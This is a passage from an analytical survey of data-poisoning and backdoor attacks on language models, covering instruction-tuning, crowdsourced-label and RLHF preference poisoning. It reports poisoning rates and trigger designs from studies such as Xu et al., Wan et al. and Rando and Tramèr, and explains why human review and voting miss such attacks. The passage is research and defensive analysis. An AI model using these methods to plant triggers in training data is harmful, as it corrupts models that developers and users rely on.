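On 500 examples, OPT-6.7B gave a typical instruction token 0.62 times as much attention as a typical input token, or 0.68 times as much with a general-purpose prefix added to the prompt. But OPT-6.7B is not instruction-tuned, so this doesn't refute the conjecture. A direct test would measure this ratio before and after instruction tuning, then check whether poisoned instructions work better in models where it is higher.

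Experiments on position suggest that the explanation may be simpler. Raghuram and colleagues repeated their film-review experiment with the phrase in other places. At the start of the review, the furthest point from the question, the phrase worked 93% of the time, compared with 99% next to the question. At random places within the review, it worked 64% of the time. If success depended on closeness to the instruction, the phrase should have worked poorly at the start. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a phrase in the middle of a text may be harder to learn from because it is a non sequitur.

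Newer models also differ in which part of a prompt influences them most. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) trained models to refuse when a trigger came after the instruction, then tested them with the trigger inside the instruction. Qwen and Llama models rarely refused, but three Gemma models still refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of inputs. Anyone making a general claim about this probably needs to name the model.

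### What a reviewer sees

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) requires that a human labeller be the judge of what is correct in a clean-label attack. Xu and colleagues' attack is clean-label even by this standard. All 69 poisoned film reviews are favourable and all 69 answers are "positive", so even a perfectly accurate reviewer will find no errors.

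Reviewers who also read the instructions would probably catch the cruder versions, such as an irrelevant sentence in place of the question. But the fluent, relevant instructions that ChatGPT wrote were more successful than the irrelevant one, at 95% against 80%, so an attacker can make the instruction look normal without lowering the success rate.

As with Raghuram and colleagues' phrase, the only sign of the attack is the instruction's pairing with one answer, which is hard to see even in a sample. A reviewer who draws 100 of the 6,920 film-review examples at random will see one poisoned example on average and has about a one in four chance of seeing two or more. Even two favourable reviews with the same sensible instruction would not look strange.

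### What a hostile contributor would need

For this attack, the attacker has to both write an instruction and decide which examples it goes with. A crowd worker who writes a separate instruction for each finished example can do this by looking at the answer and saving a particular wording for positive reviews. Raghuram and colleagues point out that a single hostile worker could be responsible for 1% of a crowdsourced dataset.

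A volunteer who writes a template affects many more examples but has less control over which answers appear with the instruction. If software applies the template to every review, the instruction appears with negative answers as well as positive ones. In the toy model, the negative examples push b down about as often as the positive ones push it up, so b stays near 0. This protection disappears if somebody later selects or edits the examples.

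The trigger also has to reach the deployed model. If a shop uses a fixed instruction to process customer reviews, a reviewer cannot change that instruction and so cannot trigger this kind of backdoor. In a public chatbot, users write their own instructions, so an attacker can type the trigger. As Raghuram and colleagues note, an innocent user might also type it by accident if it is a common phrase. A developer might also adopt the poisoned instruction as the standard wording because it reads well.

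It is less clear how closely the instruction has to match. Xu and colleagues found that the first 10% of a poisoned instruction was enough for a high success rate, but they tested this with replacement instructions that were mostly random-looking characters. Raghuram and colleagues used a phrase of three ordinary words, and keeping only one of them cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 99% to 21%. Unlike a fragment of gibberish, a single ordinary word resembles other text in the training data.

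### Effects on other tasks

A poisoned instruction can affect tasks the attacker did not tamper with. For each of the four datasets, Xu and colleagues took the model on which the attack had worked best and tested it, without further training, on 15 other datasets. These covered six types of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to and sorting news by topic. The models often gave the answer the attacker had chosen for the original task. For example, a model trained to answer "Yes" to a question about a film review may also answer "Yes" when asked whether a conclusion follows.

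The evidence is narrower than it sounds, because three of the 15 datasets are successive rounds of one inference benchmark and two others contain film reviews. The researchers also counted the attacker's answer as a success even when it was not a valid answer to the new task. A user would immediately notice some of those invalid answers.

The attacker can also reuse an instruction. Xu and colleagues took the one that ChatGPT had written for film reviews and used it unchanged to poison the other three datasets. It worked better on each than the best attack that poisoned the input text, even though an instruction about reviews makes little sense when paired with a tweet. The backdoor also survived more training. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on another of the four datasets, the attack still succeeded 74% to 100% of the time.

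### Later tests on newer models

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs more testing on open-ended writing. Classification suits an attacker who cannot change the answers, because plenty of training examples, such as positive film reviews, already have the answer the attacker wants. Far fewer poems mention a particular country, so an attacker who wants a model to mention it in poems will usually have to write the poems too. In the original paper, Xu and colleagues replaced the answers as well as the instructions when they made LLaMA2 produce insulting sentences, with success rates of 93% to 96%.

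Most later work also lets the attacker choose the responses as well as the instructions. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that research on clean-label poisoning has mainly dealt with classification. It reports a backdoor that models learned from harmless responses, but the attacker still chose those responses.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) comes closest to comparing generations of models. Kim and Lee put four types of trigger in the instructions of 20% of the Alpaca dataset and changed the responses to either rude replies or unhelpful refusals. Across the eight combinations, the attack success rate averaged 89% on Llama2-7B and 66% on the newer Qwen3-8B, and it was lower on Qwen3-8B in seven of the eight. For the rare-word trigger with rude responses, the rates were 83.5% and 48.6%. The two models come from different companies, so the gap may have little to do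 with age. The attack was also easier to notice than Xu and colleagues', because Qwen3-8B handled 90% of ordinary instructions correctly after clean training but between 58% and 88% after poisoning.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended writing on 12 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The attacker added 10 instruction-response pairs to 1,000 ordinary ones to make the model mention a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it did a particular task. On poem writing, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and its worst-case success rate was above 70% for 11 of the 12 models. On other tasks, the chosen content appeared in fewer than 1% of responses. The success rate fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs.

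The poisoned examples in that experiment needed no odd wording in the instruction, because the task itself was the trigger. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) point out in *Localize-and-Detect* that an auditor then has no particular string of text to insert or remove. A developer who checked the instructions would find nothing wrong, unlike in Xu and colleagues' attack, where the answers were correct and the problem was in the instructions.

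Li and colleagues reran three other attacks, which poison instruction data by changing the responses, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One attack, meant to insert a brand name into responses to any instruction, poisoned 10% of the data and succeeded only 4% to 7% of the time. Another used long triggers to get past safety training, poisoned 4.5% of the data, and succeeded 56% to 96% of the time. The third was meant to make models write negatively about a chosen topic but made them more positive, possibly because a newer model had generated the poisoned responses.

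These results also cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' suggestion that larger models are easier to poison because they follow instructions more readily. In their tests, the two largest FLAN-T5 models were usually more vulnerable than the three smaller ones. Li and colleagues found no clear trend with size, and the poem-writing experiments, which covered a wider range of sizes, showed none either.

None of these newer experiments repeats the original test, in which the attacker changes the instruction but must leave a correct answer in place. The 95% figure is good evidence that an instruction can carry a backdoor on its own, but it is not a reliable estimate for a model released in 2026. Kim and Lee's results suggest that some newer models may resist better, but the comparison is loose because their attacker had 20 times the share of the data and also controlled the responses.

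## When outsiders supply the input text or the answers

Suppose the shop that sorts kettle reviews writes one instruction itself and uses it for every example. Outsiders can then no longer carry out the attack that Xu and colleagues tested. But shoppers still write the reviews, and the shop may pay crowd workers for the verdicts. An outsider who hides a trigger in a review can also set it off later, because the shop will run its finished model on new reviews, which anyone can write.

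### Who can carry out which attack

A shopper who can't choose the labels is limited to clean-label poisoning. She can put a chosen phrase in several favourable reviews and rely on honest workers to mark them "Positive". If the shop doubts its labels and pays a second team to redo them, that team will also mark her reviews "Positive". Wan and colleagues point out that clean-label poisoning in general works even if the victim supplies the labels.

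Dirty-label poisoning requires control over the answer. A worker who writes both the review and the verdict can pair a phrase with the wrong verdict. A shopper can do the same if the shop takes the verdict from the star rating she left with her review. A developer could easily overlook this case because the shopper seems to have supplied only a review.

A worker who supplies only the labels must rely on words that shoppers already use, such as a brand name, or choose carefully which reviews to mislabel.

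### Why wrong labels are cheaper

Raghuram and colleagues compared the two kinds of poisoning on the same model, with the same trigger phrase and the same training data. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small on film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. For clean-label poisoning, they added the phrase to 5% of the positive reviews. For dirty-label poisoning, they added it to 20 negative reviews, which they describe as 0.2% of the negative class, and changed those answers to "positive". They then added the phrase to negative reviews from four test sets and counted how many the model called positive:

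| Test reviews | No poisoning | Clean-label, 5% of positive reviews | Dirty-label, 20 negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST2) | 16.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 7.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 4.5% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Products (Amazon) | 6.3% | 99.99% | 100% |

Each poisoning rate is a percentage of one class. If half the reviews are positive, poisoning 5% of the positive ones poisons 2.5% of the training set, and the 0.2% rate becomes 0.1%. The 0.2% rate may itself be too high. Twenty reviews are 0.2% of 10,000, but the dataset sizes that Raghuram and colleagues list imply about 61,000 negative reviews, which would make the rate about 0.03% of that class.

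They conclude that dirty-label poisoning needs at least 25 times fewer examples, which matches the ratio of the two rates. Their SST2 counts suggest a smaller gap, since clean-label poisoning took 181 reviews to reach 99% success and dirty-label poisoning took 17 to reach 100%, a ratio of about 11. Neither ratio is based on the smallest number of examples that would have worked for each method.

The toy model from earlier shows where the gap comes from. Let a now be the total weight of the review's own words, and b the weight of the phrase. A training step of size 1 on a "Positive" example raises b by 1 − σ(a + b), the model's remaining error on that example. Suppose the model already classifies reviews well, so that a is +2 for a favourable review and −2 for an unfavourable one, and that training changes only b, which starts at 0. A favourable review with the correct answer raises b by 0.12,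 because the model already gave "Positive" a probability of 88%. An unfavourable review with the wrong answer raises it by 0.88. The model labels an unfavourable review containing the phrase "Positive" once b exceeds 2. That takes three wrongly labelled reviews or about 50 correctly labelled ones, since each correct example also makes the next increase smaller.

Wan and colleagues derive the same slope for a simple linear classifier. Raghuram and colleagues explain that in a mislabelled review, "boring" is evidence against the answer, so only the trigger can explain the answer. Researchers knew of the effect in image classifiers before either paper. According to *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a model that can classify a poisoned picture from its visible content is likely to ignore the trigger. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) reports that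 wrong-label attacks on images usually need to poison less than 1% of the training examples for almost complete success, but that people and automatic defences detect them more easily.

An attack can also fail if the poisoning rate is too low. When Raghuram and colleagues used a single neutral word as the trigger in SST2's positive reviews, the attack succeeded 10% of the time with 1% of the class poisoned, 50% with 3% and 91% with 5%. A second neutral word succeeded 6% of the time at the 3% rate and 66% at the 5% rate. Dirty-label poisoning also had a threshold, but a much lower one. About seven mislabelled reviews gave roughly 40% success, and 17 gave over 95%.

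A shopper who writes her own review can fit the trigger phrase in more easily than someone who tampers with other people's reviews. When Raghuram and colleagues moved the phrase from random places in the text to the nearest sentence boundary, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 97%. The wording at deployment need not match the original trigger exactly. In six tests that replaced one word of a trigger phrase with a near-synonym, the attack still succeeded on at least 90% of SST2 reviews in five, but on only 16% in the sixth.

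A backdoor planted through reviews of one kind of product can also work on reviews of another. When the training data contained only film reviews from SST2, the clean-label backdoor still worked on 77% of Amazon product reviews and 85% of Yelp reviews. The dirty-label version worked on 94% and 98%. In a model about ten times larger, the clean-label backdoor still worked on film reviews, but on only about 37% of reviews from either site. A shop that buys film reviews to train its model might therefore end up with a backdoor that also works on its product reviews, but how often this would happen seems to depend a lot on the model.

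### Poison that reaches tasks the attacker never touched

Those tests all involved classifying the sentiment of a review. Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoned examples for some tasks would also affect a model's behavior on others, as might happen if anyone could submit examples to a large public collection. They assumed an attacker who can add between 50 and 500 examples but cannot see the model's weights. The trigger was a famous name that could appear in ordinary text.

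They fine-tuned versions of T5, a family of language models from Google, on ten datasets with about 500 examples each. Half the datasets were about sentiment and half were about toxic comments. They spread the poisoned examples across five of them. Then they tested the models on 13 classification tasks they had not been trained on, including detecting hate speech and personal attacks. Each test text was negative and contained the name, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the favourable answer.

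With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, the dirty-label attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and the clean-label attack 55.6%. The clean-label attack's success rate rose to 71.6% with 200 examples, but only to 77.6% with 400. The model's accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

The clean-label examples were often only mildly favourable. Wan and colleagues looked for texts that a model would misjudge, then manually removed the many whose labels were wrong.

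In a broader experiment, they tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the name appeared, including summarising and answering questions. For this attack, the attacker must control the training answers and replace them with useless ones. They trained the model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In the unpoisoned model, inserting the name lowered the average score by 8.1 points, partly because the expected answers no longer fitted the altered texts. In models poisoned with the more effective kind of useless answer, inserting the name lowered the score by 39.3 points on average.

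The size of the drop depended on how many tasks the attacker could poison. With 756 poisoned examples spread over two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, barely more than without poisoning. The same number of examples spread over 36 tasks produced drops of 43 to 46 points. With 18 tasks, the drop varied from 8 to 43.5 points between training runs. A volunteer who maintains one dataset in a public collection therefore seems to pose less risk to the other tasks than someone who can submit a few examples to many datasets. Capping the number of examples each person may contribute would not address this difference, because it would not limit how many datasets those examples go into.

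Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. The dirty-label sentiment attack succeeded more than twice as often against the model with 3 billion parameters as against the one with 770 million. But in the attack meant to break every task, the smallest model lost 37 points, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.

### Altered answers that still look right

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an attack they call AutoPoison, which is harder to spot than useless answers. The attacker keeps the original instruction and replaces the answer with one that another language model has written to serve a hidden aim. The new answers mention a fast-food brand in one version of the attack and decline harmless requests, with plausible reasons, in the other.

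The experiments started with 52,000 instructions and answers by GPT-4, and 1% to 10% of the answers (520 to 5,200) were replaced. Meta's OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters were trained on this data and tested on about 15,000 instructions that people had written separately. The models mentioned the brand more often as the share of altered answers rose, and the larger models were more susceptible. The refusals also spread to new questions, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned them fastest. Neither behaviour needs a trigger, so these are not backdoors, and any customer might see them.

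Shu and colleagues call the attack clean-label because each altered answer is fluent and makes sense as a reply. This stretches a term from classification, where an answer is right or wrong. A tampered recipe that recommends a particular restaurant may still be a correct answer to the question, but a refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly is a bad answer. For a developer deciding whom to trust, the access the attack requires matters more than its name. The attacker has to control the response, so someone who can only write prompts cannot do this directly.

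Ordinary quality scores might not reveal the brand mentions. When GPT-4 graded answers to the same benchmark questions, the unaltered answers averaged 8.07, those with the brand averaged 7.95, and the refusals averaged 4.36. Shu and colleagues also report that poisoning left the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged, at about 25.4%. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%.

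The threat may also have shrunk since then. When Shu and colleagues altered 5% of the answers or fewer, Llama-2-7B resisted the brand attack better than the older Llama-7B. Li and colleagues tried a brand-insertion attack on newer small models, and it had little effect.

### Control over labels alone

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker who controls only the training labels can plant a backdoor with a trigger of his own design, at least in image classifiers.

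The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker changed 1,000 of the labels (2%) and none of the photographs. After training, when the researchers added a certain pattern to photographs of trucks, the model put 99.4% of them in the class the attacker had chosen, although no training photograph had contained the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.4% to 90.7%.

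The attacker needs few wrong labels because they choose carefully which photographs to mislabel. Jha and colleagues searched for wrong labels whose combined effect on the model's weights would resemble that of an ordinary backdoor. An attacker who mislabelled trucks at random needed about ten times as many, and the model's accuracy then fell quickly. Using fewer wrong labels also makes the attack harder to notice, since crowd workers make honest mistakes and an extra 2% might pass for carelessness.

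The attack is less reliable than its best result suggests. With a trigger of only three altered pixels, it succeeded 21% of the time with 1,000 wrong labels. With the original pattern but other network designs, the same number of wrong labels gave success rates of 48% and 81%. The attack works best if the attacker knows which photographs the developer will train on. In the test most like fine-tuning, the attacker used a small network to choose the labels, and the developer used those labels to train the last layer of a large model already trained on other images. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with 1,500 wrong labels.

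Jha and colleagues tested labels that come from another model instead of a crowd. Developers often train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and researchers had regarded this as a defence because the student sees only clean images. An ordinary backdoor worked 99.9% of the time in the teacher but only 0.2% in the student. But when Jha and colleagues designed the teacher's labels to transmit the backdoor, it passed to the student reliably, so labels from a model can be dangerous too.

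None of this shows that a text model would learn an unseen trigger from wrong labels. But a labeller of text may not need one. If some reviews mention a certain brand, he can label them all "Positive" regardless of their sentiment. The model then gets the same kind of mislabelled examples as in the dirty-label attacks of Raghuram et al. and Wan et al., except that shoppers wrote the trigger, the brand name. How well this works would depend on how often the brand appears and how many of those reviews he is given to label.

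### Workers who paste in a model's answer

A contributor can also make the provenance record wrong without meaning harm. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. To find machine-written summaries, they trained a detector on summaries from the same task, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and others newly generated by ChatGPT.

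The detector attributed 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) to a language model, or 15 (33%) with a stricter threshold. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates run from 20% to 61%. A log of keystrokes supported the result. Five workers had typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, it classed ten as machine-written.

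The researchers had deliberately picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so workers might use AI less on other tasks. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30% on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. However, the request also led to summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

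Later measurements vary widely by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged AI use by 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a site aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. In the undated *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, self-reported AI use also depended strongly on the platform and was highest on Mechanical Turk. But *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific workers said they used language models for open-ended questions.

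The companies that recruit workers also differ. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies contained text that a machine had probably written. At a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, so it had an interest in the outcome. These companies supplied survey answers, not training labels, but a developer who buys labels has a similar problem, because an industry average would be little help in detecting a bad batch from one vendor.

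The first consequence for a fine-tuning pipeline is that its records may name the wrong author. The developer believes a screened contractor wrote the response, but a commercial chatbot wrote it, and the contractor may have only skimmed it. Pasting also lets other people influence the response. When a worker pastes a review into a chatbot to get a verdict, the chatbot reads everything the shopper wrote, including any hidden instruction. If the chatbot follows that instruction, the shopper has influenced the answer as well as the input text, which was all the shopper was supposed to control. None of these studies looked for such a case, so it is a possibility to allow for, not a documented attack.

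### Random error, shared bias and deliberate poisoning

Developers often collect several judgements of the same example and take the average or the majority. Suppose n workers score how favourable a review is, and worker i gives

$$y_i = t + c + e_i$$

where t is the true value, c is an error that all the workers share, and e_i is worker i's own random error, with an average of zero and a variance of v. The average score is

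$$\bar{y} = t + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the workers' errors are independent, the last term has variance v/n, which shrinks towards zero as the developer adds workers, but the shared error c stays the same.

The same happens with votes. If five workers each independently misread 10% of reviews, the majority will be wrong on about 0.9%. If all five paste the reviews into the same chatbot and it misreads 10%, the majority will be wrong on 10%. The workers will also agree every time, which a developer could mistake for quality. "Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work" found that AI-assisted summaries were high-quality but homogeneous, so heavy AI use could plausibly reduce random errors while increasing shared ones. Shared bias also has older causes, such as ambiguous guidelines that lead every honest worker to the same mistake.

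Voting gives some protection against deliberate mislabelling, as long as the attacker is outnumbered. If 1% of accounts are hostile and three random accounts label each review, hostile accounts will have a majority on about 0.03% of reviews. Voting gives less protection if one person runs many accounts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which may mean that some of them were working together. One person with 40% of the accounts would control the majority on about 35% of reviews. An attacker who can choose which reviews to label could control more of them than these calculations suggest.

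Voting on labels cannot stop clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned examples have correct labels. A developer cannot take a vote on the input text either, since each review has only one author.

Poisoned examples can affect a model even when honest examples greatly outnumber them, because they all push the weight of one phrase in the same direction. In the toy model, only a review that contains the phrase can change b, so a million more honest reviews without it would leave b at the value the attacker gave it. Random errors do roughly cancel out when honest examples greatly outnumber them, because some wrong labels push a word's weight up, others push it down, and the mistakes are spread over thousands of different words.

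## Preference labels, and annotators who write the prompt and judge the answers

Suppose the shop now wants its model to write replies to unhappy customers. It shows an annotator a complaint and two replies, and the annotator clicks on the better one. A dishonest click is harder to catch than a false label on a kettle review, because there is often no right answer to check it against and honest people disagree. The damage a hostile annotator can do depends on what else they control. Some annotators only rank responses, others also write the prompts, and someone who publishes a preference dataset can write everything in it.

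### What one flipped label does

The reward model's loss on a comparison is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Flipping the label swaps the two responses, so Δ becomes −Δ, and the loss on that comparison changes by

$$-\log\sigma(-\Delta)-\big(-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big)=\Delta$$

In the earlier kettle example, where the gap was 1.5, the loss is 0.20 with the correct label and 1.70 with the flipped one.

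The loss also determines how strongly each label changes the scores. A correct label widens the gap Δ in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), and a flipped label narrows it in proportion to σ(Δ). At a gap of 1.5 these values are 0.18 and 0.82, so one flipped label cancels about four and a half correct ones on the same pair. The two values always add up to 1, however much the model has learned. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the equivalent result for DPO with log-linear models, in which training only adjusts the weights on fixed features. Flipping a label in these models shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the current weights.

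Now suppose that a share p of the labels on many similar comparisons are flipped and the rest are correct. The forces balance when (1 − p)(1 − σ(Δ)) = pσ(Δ), which gives

$$\sigma(\Delta)=1-p,\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With 5% of labels flipped, the gap settles at about 2.9 and the reward model still gives the better response a 95% chance of winning. It scores the worse response higher only if p, the fraction of labels flipped, exceeds one half. But this calculation assumes that nothing distinguishes the flipped comparisons from the others. If every flipped comparison contains a trigger and no other comparison does, p is 100% among comparisons with the trigger and 0% elsewhere, even if the attacker controls very little of the dataset.

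### Annotators who can only rank

An annotator who receives finished prompts and responses can change only the label. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested whether such an attacker could make a model write longer responses, which cost more when a provider charges by the token. They used a public safety dataset in which annotators had compared responses for harmlessness, and they flipped 5% of the labels, always in favour of the longer response. In one version they picked the pairs at random from those where the annotators had preferred the shorter response. In the other, called RankPoison, they selected pairs whose flipping would affect length a lot and safety little. They then ran the whole RLHF pipeline on LLaMA-7B:

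| Labels | Average response length | Share of responses longer than the clean model's | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None flipped | 63.1 tokens | n/a | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, random pairs | 73.5 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, selected pairs | 85.6 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The attack changed the reward model only modestly. The share of test pairs in which the model scored the longer response higher rose from 41.5% to 50.2%. This removed its mild bias towards short responses, which was enough for reinforcement learning to make responses about 36% longer. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a developer who tested only for safety would probably not have noticed the attack.

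A ranker can also plant a backdoor by using a trigger that already appears in prompts written by honest people. Wang and colleagues chose a common question word and flipped the preference labels only on comparisons whose prompts contained it. The poisoned model's responses were longer than the clean model's on 70.2% of prompts with the word and 54.4% of prompts without it, so the attack also had some effect on prompts without the trigger. Since the word appeared in under 25% of the prompts and the flips made up 5% of the dataset, the flips must have covered more than a fifth of the comparisons that contained the word.

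Making a model harmful by flipping labels alone seems much harder. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested this on Mistral 7B with DPO and no trigger. Flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. The 50% figure is unsurprising given the balance formula, because at p = 50% the labels no longer indicate which response is better.

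The contrast with RankPoison probably arises because honest annotators' labels counteract one attack more than the other. When a poisoned label favours a harmful response, honest annotators who judge harmlessness contradict it on every similar pair. They aren't judging length, so few of their labels counteract a preference for longer text. A developer can rely on a large honest majority only if those annotators were judging the quality the attacker wants to change.

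The number of flips also depends on which pairs the attacker can reach. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an annotator who controls only labels. For a reward model that puts learned weights w on fixed features, let d_i be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and θ_i the share of annotators who preferred the first response. Training then ends where

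$$\sum_i \sigma(w\cdot d_i)\,d_i=\sum_i \theta_i\,d_i$$

The labels affect the result only through the sum on the right, which has one entry per feature. Any two sets of flips with the same sum produce the same reward model. When there are far more comparisons than features, many sets have the same sum, and some contain fewer flips than others. Kusaka and colleagues warn that someone who labels k comparisons can therefore move the reward model further than you would expect from the number of labels alone.

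In the setting that Yang and colleagues analyse, an attacker must flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels, where β is DPO's scaling factor and g measures how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from the attacker's target. Because their loss adds up all the comparisons, adding honest data raises this minimum if the data contradicts the target, but not if it is about something else.

These calculations and RankPoison both assume an attacker who knows the whole dataset and can pick from it freely, an assumption Wang and colleagues list among their limitations. A crowd worker sees only the pairs in his own queue, so the assumption better fits someone who tampers with a stored dataset. The selection methods in an earlier study also fit that attacker better. According to *SAFER* (2025), that study manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels.

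### Annotators who also write the prompt

Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who controls the prompt as well as the preference label. The attacker works in a pipeline like Anthropic's, where the same person writes a prompt and then chooses between two responses. He writes a harmful request, adds a secret trigger, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. He wants the model to comply with any harmful request, on any subject, when the trigger is present, and to refuse as usual when it is not. Rando and Tramèr call this a universal jailbreak backdoor.

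Collecting new human judgements was too expensive, so they simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to a random subset of the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Then they trained reward models based on LLaMA-2 and tested how often the safer response got the higher score:

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B model, no trigger | 7B model, trigger | 13B model, trigger |
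|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

(One passage of the paper gives the lowest rate as 0.05%. That is a misprint, since the same passage gives the count as 212, which is 0.5% of the dataset.)

A reward model that reversed all its judgements would fall from about 73% accuracy to about 27%. Poisoning 5% of the data causes almost all of that drop in the 7B model, and poisoning 0.5% causes roughly two-thirds of it. Accuracy without the trigger doesn't fall, so a standard test of the reward model wouldn't reveal the attack. Six other triggers gave similar results. Poisoning the comparisons with the largest gap in harmfulness had about the same effect as poisoning random ones.

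Passing the backdoor from the reward model into the language model proved much harder. The researchers trained 7B and 13B language models against the poisoned 7B reward models and tested them on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the responses, with the trigger removed from the prompt so that it couldn't affect the score. The backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough with a second pass through the reinforcement learning data, although the backdoor was then weaker than with 5% and a single pass. It was also enough when only conversations about one harmful topic were poisoned, but that backdoor didn't extend far beyond the topic.

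### Why the prompts matter twice

During reinforcement learning, the attacker can't write or label responses. The poisoned reward model gives high scores to harmful responses to triggered prompts, but the language model has to generate such a response before it can be rewarded for it. This can happen only if triggered prompts also appear at this stage. Rando and Tramèr assume that they do, because the developer reuses prompts from the reward model's training data, and they call this assumption crucial. Raising the poisoning rate then helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and by giving the language model more triggered prompts to train on.

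A developer who used new prompts from people the attacker couldn't reach would break this link. The reward model would still have its backdoor, but the trigger would never appear in the language model's training prompts. Rando and Tramèr did not test this. Reusing only some of the prompts would at least dilute the attack. In Anthropic's 2022 pipeline, a language model generated most of the prompts for this stage, so a trigger in 5% of the reused prompts would have appeared in only about 1.4% of all prompts, unless the model had copied it from its human examples.

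A developer can't catch this attacker just by looking for harmful requests, because safety data is full of requests that annotators wrote to find out where the model misbehaves. Harmful responses belong there too, because the reward model has to learn to give them low scores. A filter that removed both would leave nothing to learn safety from. Choosing the worse response is also weak evidence of an attack, since Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Only the trigger doesn't belong in the data, and an attacker can choose one that looks harmless.

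### Is RLHF robust?

Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is "surprisingly robust" to their attack and that a 5% rate may be impractical. They suggest that whatever lets RLHF handle a lot of honest disagreement may also let it handle poisoned labels. The balance formula gives some reason to doubt this hypothesis, because honest disagreement is spread over all the prompts while the flipped labels are concentrated on the triggered ones. The poisoned reward models support that doubt, since 212 comparisons were enough to reverse most of their judgements. Any protection seems to have come from the second stage.

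Some of the experiment's limits made the attacker look weaker than a real one might be. The responses in the public dataset came from Anthropic's models, not the LLaMA-2 models under attack, so the attacker couldn't test prompts on his target and keep the ones that worked. Other limits favoured the attacker, because the simulated developer checked no labels and reused every prompt. The 5% is a share of the harmlessness comparisons only. Adding the roughly 44,000 comparisons in the basic helpfulness part of the dataset would make the same poisoned records about 2.5% of the total.

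The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also loose. Rando and Tramèr contrast the 5% poisoning rate their attack needed with the roughly 100 examples that Wan and colleagues needed, but Wan and colleagues had the much narrower aim of making a model misjudge texts that mention a name. When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning, poisoning 5% or 10% of the data produced no universal backdoor. They conclude that RLHF makes small attacks harder but helps successful ones generalise.

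The quality of the final models is another reason for caution. In the paper's samples, the models with 10% poisoning answered several untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis. A reward model trained for harmlessness may score such answers well, but a person testing the chatbot would notice them straight away. The researchers say their pipeline was fragile and sometimes produced badly formed text. The 5% figure is therefore best read as a result for one pipeline with models of up to 13 billion parameters, and developers of larger models can't rely on it as a safety margin.

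### Contributors who insert whole comparisons

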